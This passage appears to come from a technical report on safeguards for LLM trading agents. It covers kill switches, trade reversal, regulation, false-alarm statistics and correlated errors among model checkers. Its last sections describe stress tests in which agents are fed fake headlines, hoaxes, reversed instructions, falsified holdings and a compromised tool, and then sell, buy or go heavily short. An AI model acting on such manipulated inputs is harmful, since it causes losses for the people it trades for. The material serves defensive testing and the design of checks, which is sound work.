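A crashed checker is as silent as a working one with nothing to report, so the gate should require explicit approval within a time limit and treat silence as a refusal. The halt must also work without a model, although none of the 15 academic designs in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* describes a halt that bypasses the language model.

A resting stop order at the broker gives some protection when both the agent and the checker are down. But a kill switch that cancels every open order also cancels the stops and leaves the position unprotected. ESMA expects a firm to be able to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, with a single decision. A switch built this way can cancel the purchases and leave the protective sales in place.

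### Undoing a trade

Suppose an agent misreads a signal and orders 15,000 shares of a stock. It has bought 10,000 at $50.05 when the checker notices.

The checker first cancels the 5,000 shares that have not yet traded. A cancellation is only a request, and the exchange may fill more of the order before it arrives. If another 2,000 shares trade in that time, a checker that immediately sells the 10,000 already bought will still hold 2,000. It therefore has to wait for the broker to confirm the final count before selling. Zhang's system labels a trade "pending" only while it is asking the broker about it. Once it stops asking, it reports the status as unconfirmed. It also keeps the order time separate from the trade time, because confusing the two once misled the operator by 17 hours.

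Suppose the cancellation works and the agent holds exactly 10,000 shares. The second step is to sell them, and the best available price is $49.80:

10,000 × ($50.05 − $49.80) = $2,500, before fees

Part of this loss was unavoidable once the agent had bought. If buyers were offering $49.95 when the agent paid $50.05, selling back immediately would have cost $1,000. The other $1,500 came from the price falling in the meantime, or from the sale itself pushing it down. Selling more slowly pushes the price down less but leaves the account exposed for longer. Profit is a poor test of whether the checker was right to step in, because the same error would have made money if the price had risen.

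The third step, asking the exchange to cancel the trade, rarely helps. US exchanges can cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, and a party normally has 30 minutes to ask. Under their traditional guidelines for regular trading hours, the price must differ from a reference price, usually the last trade, by at least 10% for stocks up to $25, 5% for those up to $50 and 3% above that. If the last trade was also at $50.05, the agent would have had to pay about $51.55 to qualify. Under the exchanges' 2022 revision, a trade inside the Limit Up-Limit Down bands normally stands however far its price is from the reference. For large stocks the band is 5% either way for most of the day, so a buyer could overpay by $2.50 on a $50 stock, or $25,000 on 10,000 shares, with no right to have the trade cancelled.

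Narrow annulment rules are fair to the seller, who may have already used the money. But they do little to reverse trades based on misread signals, because the exchange checks only whether the price was wrong. Here the price was fine, although the agent's reason for buying was wrong.

Blockchain trades are hard to reverse because there is usually no central authority that can cancel them. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep in common, and they accept a transfer if the owner's secret key has signed it. The signature is valid even if the trading agent misread the market. Reversing the transfer later would require most of the network to agree to change the ledger. Ethereum's users did this in 2016, after an attacker drained about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO, but a minority refused and continued the old ledger as Ethereum Classic. Users will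 not do this for one trader's mistake. Some issuers of dollar-backed tokens can freeze them, and a recipient can choose to send the money back. Otherwise, a check is useful only before the transfer is signed.

The final step is to repair the agent's own state. Its memory may now contain the misreading, perhaps as a lesson for the future, and the rule that triggered the purchase is marked as used. Yesterday's copy of the agent's state records no shares, so if it is restored before the sale is complete, the agent will have no record of the shares it still holds and may buy again. The checker should first match the records to the broker's, then remove the false entries, and only then let someone re-arm the rules.

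Approving a proposal based on an old copy of the strategy file can also undo good changes. While Zhang's system was being built, a reviewer found that approving an outdated proposal would have reversed a later change that had tightened a stop. The system now applies a proposal only if the strategy file is byte-for-byte identical to the version the proposal started from, and every change gets a higher version number. Undoing a change in such a system means writing a new version, which keeps the mistake on record. Replaying messages from before a crash is also risky, because an old message may cause the agent to propose the same order twice. Zhang's code accepts losing a message instead, since the operator can see the loss and send the message again.

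### What the law requires of firms

The main US rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers that access. The SEC introduced it in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). These brokers must maintain controls that limit their financial exposure and reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with an erroneous price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, with limited exceptions, and review them every year. Someone who runs an agent through an ordinary brokerage account has no duties under this rule, but the agent's orders still pass through the broker's controls.

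RTS 6, which applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, is more specific than Rule 15c3-5. The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately, so it must know which algorithm sent each one. Rule 15c3-5 has no separate requirement for such a kill switch. RTS 6 also requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages, as well as alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. A firm must be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading. It must test its controls, including the kill switch, once a year at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. A firm that gives clients direct access to an exchange must apply its own controls to their orders, separate from the clients' controls, and only that firm may change the limits.

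These duties partly determine whether a check should fail open or closed. If the law requires every order to pass a price and size check, a firm can't lawfully bypass that check when it breaks. The firm has more freedom with checks that the law doesn't require.

Checks on inputs fall mostly into that second group. Rule 15c3-5 covers orders and exposure, and it doesn't require a broker to test whether a customer's agent read the VIX correctly. RTS 6 comes somewhat closer, because a firm must verify before launch that its algorithm properly processes the data it receives from the exchange, and its emergency plans must consider the loss or alteration of critical data. But the mandatory checks before each live order examine the order itself. An agent that mistakes a VIX of 18 for a fraction and buys $88 of stock instead of $8,800 breaks no limit in either rule.

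ESMA's non-binding February 2026 briefing updates the interpretation of RTS 6 without changing the law. It mentions warnings about old data feeds as an example for firms that don't trade by algorithm. For firms that do, it recommends considering new tests after changing a data feed, changing the kill switch or retraining a model. Many small recalibrations can also add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm whose agent runs on a rented language model could reasonably treat the supplier's updates the same way.

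ESMA acknowledges that RTS 6 doesn't specifically address AI, and the EU's AI Act doesn't currently list AI trading as a high-risk use. But an LLM agent that sets the price, size or timing of an order counts as algorithmic trading, even if a person approves each order. ESMA's review of firms' controls in 2024 found that most firms had them, though practices often differed and weren't always robust.

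In the US, the debate has moved towards agents that all react alike. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reports that in June 2026 Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions by AI trading agents. It also cites a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures. That figure covers banks' AI in general, so it is weak evidence about trading desks, which have had order limits for years.

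### The Bank of England and market-wide limits

Each of these controls covers one firm or one broker's clients. *Agents of change* (2026) is a speech that Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, gave on 30 June at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra. She argued that if many agents respond alike to the same trigger, they could amplify volatility in a crisis. The Bank is experimenting with simulations, with the German central bank and the innovation arm of the BIS, to learn which features of an agent cause herding. Breeden said this work could also explore "whether guardrails are needed", comparable to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

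That is a research question, though some coverage made it sound more definite. Seers (2026) listed the switches among measures "under consideration", and Computer Weekly put them in its headline, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Breeden gave no design, threshold or date. She said trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

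In January, members of Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England and the UK's financial conduct regulator of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes a letter in which the Bank rejected this criticism and pointed to its scenario analysis and simulations.

There are also reasons to doubt that an additional switch would help. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* already requires trading venues to have mechanisms for managing volatility, so a new switch would have to catch something those miss. This may be possible, since the US pause never started in 300 simulated runs in which agents sold on a fake headline. But a switch that reacts to AI faults rather than prices needs someone to diagnose the fault during a crash, and researchers took months to work out why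 the VIX had reached 66 on 5 August 2024. A mistaken halt would also prevent people who need to sell from doing so, and pauses on real exchanges have sometimes done harm. If London alone stopped trading, agents could move their orders to New York or sell related assets elsewhere.

The hardest practical problem may be deciding which trading to stop. ESMA describes professional trading without algorithms as now an exception, so a switch that stopped all algorithms would close most of the market. A switch that stopped only the orders relying on one faulty language model would do far less damage, but the authorities would have to know which orders those are. RTS 6 requires a firm to trace each order to an algorithm, but not to tell the exchange which language model the algorithm used.

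## The statistics of false halts, missed errors and shared mistakes

Even a very accurate checker can raise mostly false alarms, because misreadings are rare. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions and misreads a signal in 10 of them. If its checker catches 95% of the misreadings and wrongly flags 1% of the correct decisions, it will raise about 100 false alarms and about 10 correct ones.

True alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

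False alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

Share of alarms that are right: 9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9) ≈ 8.7%

Many people would guess that an alarm from this checker is about 95% likely to be right. Statisticians call this mistake the base-rate fallacy, because it ignores how rarely errors occur in the first place (the base rate). Bayes' theorem gives the general formula. If p is the share of decisions that contain an error, d the share of errors that the checker catches, and f the share of correct decisions that it flags, then

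share of alarms that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied this formula to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged only 1 in 100,000 of the other records, about a third of its alarms would be false. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, about 98% would be false.

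Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a detector far more than the detection rate does. In the trading example, catching all ten misreadings would raise the share of correct alarms only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

The checker is almost always right when it passes a decision. The roughly 9,891 decisions it passes contain an average of 0.5 misreadings, or about 1 in 20,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 without a checker.

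Axelsson also expected frequent false alarms to teach a security officer to ignore all alarms, as staff have done before some trading losses. He mentions that burglars do best to defeat an alarm system during the day, when the guards are used to false alarms. An automatic halt still triggers after many false alarms, but a person who has lifted ten false halts this month probably won't check the eleventh halt very carefully.

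### When a halt is worth its cost

Whether an 8.7% chance of error justifies a halt depends on what each mistake costs. Let F be the cost of a false halt, such as missed profit, and M the extra loss from letting an error through instead of halting. If q is the probability that the alarm is right, halting costs (1 − q)F on average and trading on costs qM. Halting is cheaper when

q > F / (F + M)

With F = $2,000 and M = $50,000, the threshold is 3.8%, so the checker should halt. On average, halting costs about $1,830 and ignoring the alarm costs about $4,340.

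In a stressed market, a false halt can cost much more, for example if it leaves a position unhedged. If F rises to $10,000, the threshold rises to 16.7% and the same alarm no longer justifies a halt. Halting would cost about $9,130 on average, while ignoring the alarm would still cost about $4,340. A missed error may also cost more in a stressed market. If M rose fivefold as well, the threshold would return to 3.8%, because it depends only on the ratio of the two costs.

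Over all 10,000 decisions, ten misreadings cost $500,000 without a checker. With a checker that halts on every alarm, the total is about $225,000 if F, the cost of a false halt, is $2,000. If F is $10,000, the total is over $1 million, and the firm would be better off without the checker.

Milder responses have lower thresholds. If the suspect order is a purchase, the restricted state still lets the agent sell, so a false alarm might cost $500. That would put the threshold at 1%. An alarm that is 8.7% likely to be right would then justify restricting the agent but not halting it completely.

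Stress also changes how often alarms are correct. If misreadings became ten times as common, the share of correct alarms would rise from 8.7% to 49%. If the checker also raised ten times as many false alarms per correct decision, the share would fall back to about 9%. Both changes will probably occur together in a checker that relies on jump tests, so a threshold based on calm days could be much too high or much too low.

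*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in computer security, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies with a waiting time. A trading checker can also wait, for example by requesting a fresh quote before it halts. If this second test is as accurate as the first and independent of it, it will confirm about nine true alarms and one false one, so 90% of the confirmed alarms will be true. But if half of the false alarms also set off the second test, only 15% of the confirmed alarms will be true. Waiting can also lose money, because the price keeps moving.

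### Counting alarms on a live feed

Small false-alarm rates add up quickly when a checker tests a feed every minute. US stock exchanges are open for 390 minutes a day. Suppose a checker raises an alarm whenever a price change is more than three standard deviations above average. If price changes follow a bell curve, this happens by chance with probability 0.00135:

One stock: 0.00135 × 390 ≈ 0.5 false alarms a day

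500 stocks: 0.00135 × 390 × 500 ≈ 263 false alarms a day

Testing for drops as well as rises doubles the number of false alarms. A one-sided test needs a limit of about 4.4 standard deviations to reduce false alarms to one a day across 500 stocks.

Real price changes have fat tails, meaning that extreme moves are much more common than a bell curve predicts. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is a standard curve with fat tails. If price changes followed it, with the same standard deviation as before, the limit of three would produce about 1,350 false alarms a day instead of 263, and the limit of 4.4 about 457 instead of one. Raising the limit therefore helps much less than the bell curve suggests.

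Volatility also changes over time. If it doubles and the checker keeps using the old standard deviation, a limit of three standard deviations is effectively 1.5. Even under a bell curve, the checker would then raise 26 false alarms a day per stock, or about 13,000 across 500 stocks. If volatility halves instead, the limit is effectively six, and the checker will miss faults it should catch on a quiet day.

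The obvious remedy is to update the standard deviation continuously. One common method computes

new variance = 0.94 × old variance + 0.06 × (latest change)²

With minute-by-minute data, the variance estimate takes about 11 minutes to move halfway to a new level. After a sudden rise in volatility, the checker will raise too many alarms for perhaps half an hour. A faster update shortens this period, but then a few faulty prices can inflate the standard deviation so much that the checker misses later faults.

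Many stocks become volatile together, so the alarms come in clusters. An average of 263 alarms a day may mean several weeks with few alarms and one day with thousands. The agent probably most needs to sell on that day, so counting halts per calm hour understates the harm they do.

### Small errors that persist

A test that looks at one reading at a time can miss a small error that persists, such as a feed that has drifted slightly above its second source. The CUSUM test, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations until they become conspicuous. Let z be the current difference between the two sources, measured in standard deviations from its usual value. The checker starts with S = 0 and computes each minute

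new S = max(0, old S + z − k)

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test raises an alarm when its running sum S exceeds a limit h. An allowance k, often 0.5, is subtracted from each difference to keep ordinary noise from accumulating. Suppose k is 0.5, h is 5, and every difference is 1.5 standard deviations too high. S then rises by 1 a minute and crosses the limit on the sixth reading. A test that checks each reading against a limit of three standard deviations would never raise an alarm for this error.

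A standard approximation for the average time to an alarm is

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), where Δ = average z − k and b = h + 1.166

For k = 0.5 and one reading a minute, it gives the CUSUM figures in this table:

| Test | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 338 minutes | 8 minutes |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 938 minutes | 10 minutes |
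| CUSUM, h = 8 | 19,100 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Single readings, limit of 3 | 741 minutes | 44 minutes |

Raising the CUSUM threshold h by 1 adds about two minutes of delay and makes false alarms almost three times rarer. This is worthwhile for a slow drift, but the agent keeps trading on the shifted data during the delay. With h = 8, CUSUM also does not flag a single jump of five standard deviations, so a checker still needs the ordinary jump test for sudden faults.

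The table assumes that readings follow a bell curve and don't depend on each other. The VIX violates the second assumption because high values tend to follow high values. A CUSUM test on the index itself would raise an alarm whenever volatility rose. The difference between two sources should fit these assumptions better, because a real rise in volatility affects both.

### Why two checkers miss the same errors

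If two independent checkers each miss 5% of errors and every case is equally hard, 5% × 5% = 0.25% of errors would get past both. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) works out what happens when some cases are harder than others. It studies programs that different people write to the same specification, but the argument also applies to checkers.

Imagine a large population of checkers, and let θ be the share of them that would miss the error in a given case. A checker picked at random misses that error with probability θ, and two checkers picked separately both miss it with probability θ². Writing E for the average over all cases,

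P(one checker misses) = E[θ]

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The last step follows from the definition of variance, Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])², so the probability of a joint miss is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of case difficulty.

Eckhardt and Lee give an example with two coins. Under one condition, each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another, 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails in 26% of tosses instead of the 25% expected from independent coins. The difference arises because the coins share the same condition, even though neither influences the other.

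With checkers, the gap can be much larger. Suppose each misses 5% of errors overall, but 40% in the hardest tenth of cases. It must then miss about 1.1% of the others, and

P(both miss) = 0.1 × 0.40² + 0.9 × 0.011² ≈ 1.6%

If two checkers each miss 5% of errors, and 1.6% of errors get past both, the shared miss rate is more than six times the 0.25% that independence predicts. When one checker misses an error, the other also misses it 32% of the time, because the errors that one checker misses tend to be hard to detect.

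A low failure rate doesn't protect against shared mistakes. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and about 99% of inputs never cause a failure. Taking the majority answer of five such programs reduces failures by a factor of about 100, but the factor would be over 100,000 if the programs failed independently. On inputs where most of the population of programs fails, adding programs to the vote makes a wrong answer more likely.

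The formula assumes that both checkers come from the same population. If they are of different kinds, such as a program and a language model, the covariance of their difficulties replaces the variance, and it can be negative. Suppose the program misses 40% of errors in one tenth of cases, the model misses 40% in a different tenth, and each misses 1.1% elsewhere. Each still misses 5% overall, but they miss the same error only 0.1% of the time, compared with 0.25% if their misses were independent. So it may be worth choosing a second checker that does well where the first does badly, even if it is no more accurate overall.

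### Tests of independently written programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a direct test of independence. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to one specification without discussing the task with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

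Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But on 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together. The test statistic implies that there would have been only about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

The faults came from ordinary human mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with rounded numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. Programs written at different universities still shared faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several with others.

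Supporters of redundant programming disputed the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper concerns one small program and claims only that calculations which assume independence can overstate the benefits of redundancy, not that redundancy is useless.

Programs written by AI coding agents also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to five agent systems with 23 underlying models, in three programming languages. Of the resulting 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further cases, two or more of these programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with an expected 115 if their failures were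 independent. Many programs had used the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, and the two aren't always the same. Changing the agent or the programming language didn't eliminate the shared failures.

Taking the majority answer from three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 when Ron and colleagues tried every possible group. However, more than half of all the individual failures came from one bad program, which the other two members of a group can easily outvote. Voting couldn't remove the shared fault, and the worst groups still failed on 419 cases, the same number on which programs failed together within each of the three languages.

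A trading firm can't easily measure this overlap in its own checkers. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption for software that must almost never fail. Trading checkers have a milder version of this problem. If one decision in 1,000 involves a misreading and the checkers jointly miss 1.6% of misreadings, a firm would see a joint miss about once in 62,000 decisions, or about once in 25 years at ten decisions a day. The firm can measure the overlap much faster by planting errors, although planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones.

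### How often language models share mistakes

Language models often make the same mistakes, even when competing companies build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. For 349 models on a second set of questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, as did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies.

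Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade another's. The grader accepted wrong answers that it shared, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. It also rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong, so it underrated more accurate models. In trading, accepting a wrong answer would be a missed error, and rejecting a correct one would be a false halt. A firm that uses a weaker model to check a stronger one should expect quite a few false halts.

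Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how much independent evidence a panel of models contains. If k models have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

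In Kohli's data, the correct answer was the one most of 100 people chose, and a third of the items came from those people disagreed on most, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. But in a separate test, where the models chose the better of two responses, the panel was also worth about two independent votes.

Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall to item difficulty. This doesn't contradict Eckhardt and Lee, because the two measure difficulty differently. Kohli uses disagreement among people, whereas Eckhardt and Lee's θ is the share of models that fail. A question that people find easy but almost every model gets wrong is hard in Eckhardt and Lee's sense.

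Newer models don't seem to be more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses 91–93% of the time, but the correlation of their errors averaged 0.56. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

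| Models | Task | Average error correlation | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | Which response is better? | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | Which response is better? | 0.56 | 1.4 |
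| GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | Forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.2 (from Kohli's formula) |

None of these tasks involves reading a market feed. The closest evidence comes from studies that *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites. In one, ten forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. In another, the stock-price predictions of eight language models tended to move together.

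As a rough calculation, suppose an agent and its checker each choose wrongly between two readings 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, the checker would catch 92% of the agent's errors by disagreeing with them. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong in about 4.8% of cases instead of 0.64%, and the checker would catch only about 40% of the agent's errors.

Hossain and colleagues found that leading models and small open models share far fewer errors, with an average correlation of 0.07. In the same calculation, a small model that is wrong 34% of the time would catch about 55% of the agent's errors, more than the leading model would. But it would also flag about a third of the agent's correct decisions, compared with 3.5% for the leading model. That many false halts would make the small model useless as a gate, though it could still help select cases for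 closer review.

A majority vote doesn't correct mistakes that most of the models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A lone dissenting model may therefore be a useful reason for a checker to look again at the source, even if it is a poor reason to halt trading.

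Average correlation can also understate the value of a different kind of check. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that a signal from another source of evidence may help mainly in a small, identifiable set of cases, and that an average over all cases hides this benefit. A unit check in code might add nothing on thousands of ordinary readings, where it agrees with a language model's verdict, and still be worth running if it caught the one case in which both the agent and the model read 18% as 0.18%.

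### When any checker may halt

Letting any checker halt the agent reduces missed errors but multiplies false halts. If n independent checkers each flag a share f of correct decisions, at least one of them flags

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With five checkers and f = 1%, the combined false-alarm rate is 4.9%. In the 10,000-decision example, the checkers catch practically all ten misreadings but raise about 490 false alarms, so only 2% of the alarms are right. That is below the 3.8% needed to justify a halt, even if each false halt costs $2,000. One checker alone would be accurate enough.

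The next table compares several rules when a false halt costs $2,000 and a missed error costs $50,000. It assumes that the checkers are independent and that each catches 95% of misreadings.

| Rule | False halts | Missed errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 0 | 10 | $500,000 |
| One checker | 99.9 | 0.5 | $225,000 |
| Two checkers, either may halt | 198.8 | 0.025 | $399,000 |
| Two checkers, both must agree | 1.0 | 0.975 | $51,000 |
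| Five checkers, any may halt | 489.6 | Almost 0 | $979,000 |

If either of two checkers can halt trading, the second prevents about half a missed error, saving $24,000, but adds 99 false halts, which cost $198,000. Requiring both to agree is much cheaper here, but letting either one halt becomes the cheapest of these two-checker rules when a missed error costs more than about $416,000. Letting either checker halt therefore makes sense for errors that could ruin the account.

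Shared mistakes weaken both rules. Requiring two checkers to agree removes no false alarms if they always raise the same ones, and letting either one halt trading catches no extra errors if they always miss the same ones. The $51,000 in the table is therefore a best case for two similar language models. If half of one checker's false alarms also set off the other, requiring agreement would produce 50 false halts instead of one and cost about $149,000, which is still less than using one checker alone.

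A firm can also use different rules for different orders. Steward lets either the coded rules or the LLM Risk Manager stop a planned trade, which suits purchases because false halts there do fairly little harm. For sales that reduce risk, it would be safer to halt only when two checkers that use different data agree.

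## Experiments that give trading models wrong or missing information

Researchers have begun to test trading agents by giving them false headlines, prices or account records, or by withholding a number they normally see. These experiments provide fairly clear evidence of how agents fail, but much less of how many failures a checker would catch, because most of them don't include a checker.

### A fake headline and four real hoaxes

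*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, also by Wang and Saxena, tests how three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) react to bad news that may be false. Each model received 108 market snapshots showing a stock, its price over the last five minutes and a holding of 300 shares. Half also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The snapshots covered three stocks, nine recent price changes from −6% to +6%, and two positions, one just bought and one already down 3%. The model had to answer with a single order to buy, sell or hold. Each snapshot was given to each model three times because the models' answers vary.

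DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case with the headline, and Luna sold in 77%. They sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. Without the headline, Luna never traded, DeepSeek sold in eight of the nine cases where the price had fallen 6% and the position was already at a loss, and Gemini sometimes bought and sometimes sold after a fall.

Changing the headline made little difference. Wang and Saxena also tried headlines about a cut in the company's forecast and the resignation of its chief executive. For each headline, DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20. This was also true with a prompt that imitated a team of models, including a risk manager that urged the trader to protect its capital. Such a risk manager is a poor substitute for a checker because protecting capital is itself a reason to sell.

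The models then read four hoaxes that had moved real markets. A fake press release in 2000 cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. The other two were a 2022 tweet from a fake account of the drug company Eli Lilly and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. The table shows how often each model sold.

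| News | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsourced report of an SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet, without the president's name | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna chose to hold in 318 of its 324 answers on the AP tweet and the Pentagon report, and 307 of those answers noted that the news needed confirmation, which is what a checker should do. But Luna rarely held when the SEC report had no source, and it never held on the Emulex press release. Perhaps bad news about the company itself seems a more direct reason to sell than an explosion in Washington. An operator can't count on Luna to be cautious when caution is needed.

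The AP tweet also shows how a test can overstate a model's ability to judge news. The original tweet named Barack Obama, which Wang and Saxena changed to "the President" in the main test. With the original name, Gemini sold in only 28% of its answers, compared with 96% in the main test. Of the 116 answers in which it didn't sell, 98 mentioned the 2013 hack or called the news a hoax. Gemini seems to have remembered the event rather than judged the claim, since changing one name was enough to make it sell. A firm that tests its checker on famous hoaxes may therefore learn only whether the checker remembers them, not whether it can detect a new one.

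A rule that checks only the source would probably have done no better, because the four hoaxes reached the public through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a wire service, all of which looked credible. The checker would need confirmation from someone who knew about the event independently.

These single-prompt tests did not include the same kind of headline when it is known to be true. Selling after a real accounting investigation may be sensible. A checker that blocked every sale after bad news would score perfectly on the hoaxes, but it would also stop its owner from selling when the news was real. The tests therefore show that the models act on false news, but not how well they can tell it from true news. The models also could not search for a second report before answering, though a deployed agent might be able to.

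### False news, instructions and account records

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) followed agents over a month instead of asking them for single orders. The agents started with $5,000 and traded about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100 index on recorded prices from October 2025. Adaptive agents decided which tools to use, while procedural agents always went through the same steps of analysis, decision and order. Each experiment falsified only one part of the agent's information.

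| What was false | Agent | Return without tampering | Return with tampering | Effect on positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and social-media posts | Adaptive | 11.59% | 5.26% | Largest holding reached 77% of the account, against 80% with real news |
| Instructions, with their direction reversed | Adaptive | 7.81% | 0.89% | 391 trades instead of 47, and almost everything in one stock at the peak |
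| Stored record of past trades | Adaptive | 7.81% | 1.88% | Average share invested fell from 75% to 59% |
| Stored record of past trades | Procedural | 0.99% | −0.17% | Average share invested rose from 24% to 31% |
| Current holdings | Adaptive | 7.81% | 9.83% | Average share invested rose from 75% to 88% |
| Current holdings | Procedural | 0.91% | −61.02% | Average exposure reached 6.5 times the account |

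The worst loss came from a false number about the agent's own account, not about the market. The procedural agent's record always showed holdings of a certain stock, so the agent sold some each time it rebalanced. Once it had no shares left, every further sale added to a short position, which loses money when the price rises. The account fell as much as 92% from its peak.

The prices were correct, so all the usual tests of a price feed would have passed. Even the restricted state, which allows only orders that reduce risk, could have let these sales through. Its rule compares the order with the recorded number of shares held, and if that number is wrongly positive, a sale appears to reduce risk. The true holdings were in a separate file, so a checker that subtracted one figure from the other would have found the fault. Yan and colleagues did not test such a checker.

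The adaptive agent had the opposite fault. Its record always showed that it held none of the stock, so it kept buying. Because the stock rose, the agent earned 9.83% instead of 7.81%, and a check of its profit alone would have missed the fault.

The adaptive agent's largest holding never exceeded 39% of its account without news, but reached 80% with real news and 77% with fake news. Access to news, true or false, seems to have made it concentrate its bets. The procedural agent earned 5.83% on fake news, which Yan and colleagues describe as close to its normal result, but its normal return was about 0.9% in their other tests. The higher return probably reflects some other difference between the runs, so it doesn't show that the agent can resist false information.

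### Several sources that share one channel

In another *TradeTrap* experiment, one compromised tool supplied the agent with both prices and social-media posts. On 22 October the agent read that Microsoft had fallen 61% to $200 and Apple 60% to $100. It bought five shares of Microsoft and nine of Apple. The next day the tool showed that both had recovered, and the agent sold everything.

Here the price feed, the posts on X and the posts on Reddit counted as three sources, but they all came through the same tool. If a channel is compromised 1% of the time, three channels that fail independently would all be compromised about once in a million times, while a single shared channel could make all three sources false once in a hundred times. Agreement between the sources is then almost no evidence that they are accurate, because whoever controls the tool can make them match.

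So a checker should count the routes by which information arrives, not the names of the sources. It also needs its own connection to at least one source. A quote from the broker would have been enough here, since Microsoft wasn't trading at $200. A simple test for price jumps would also have raised an alarm.

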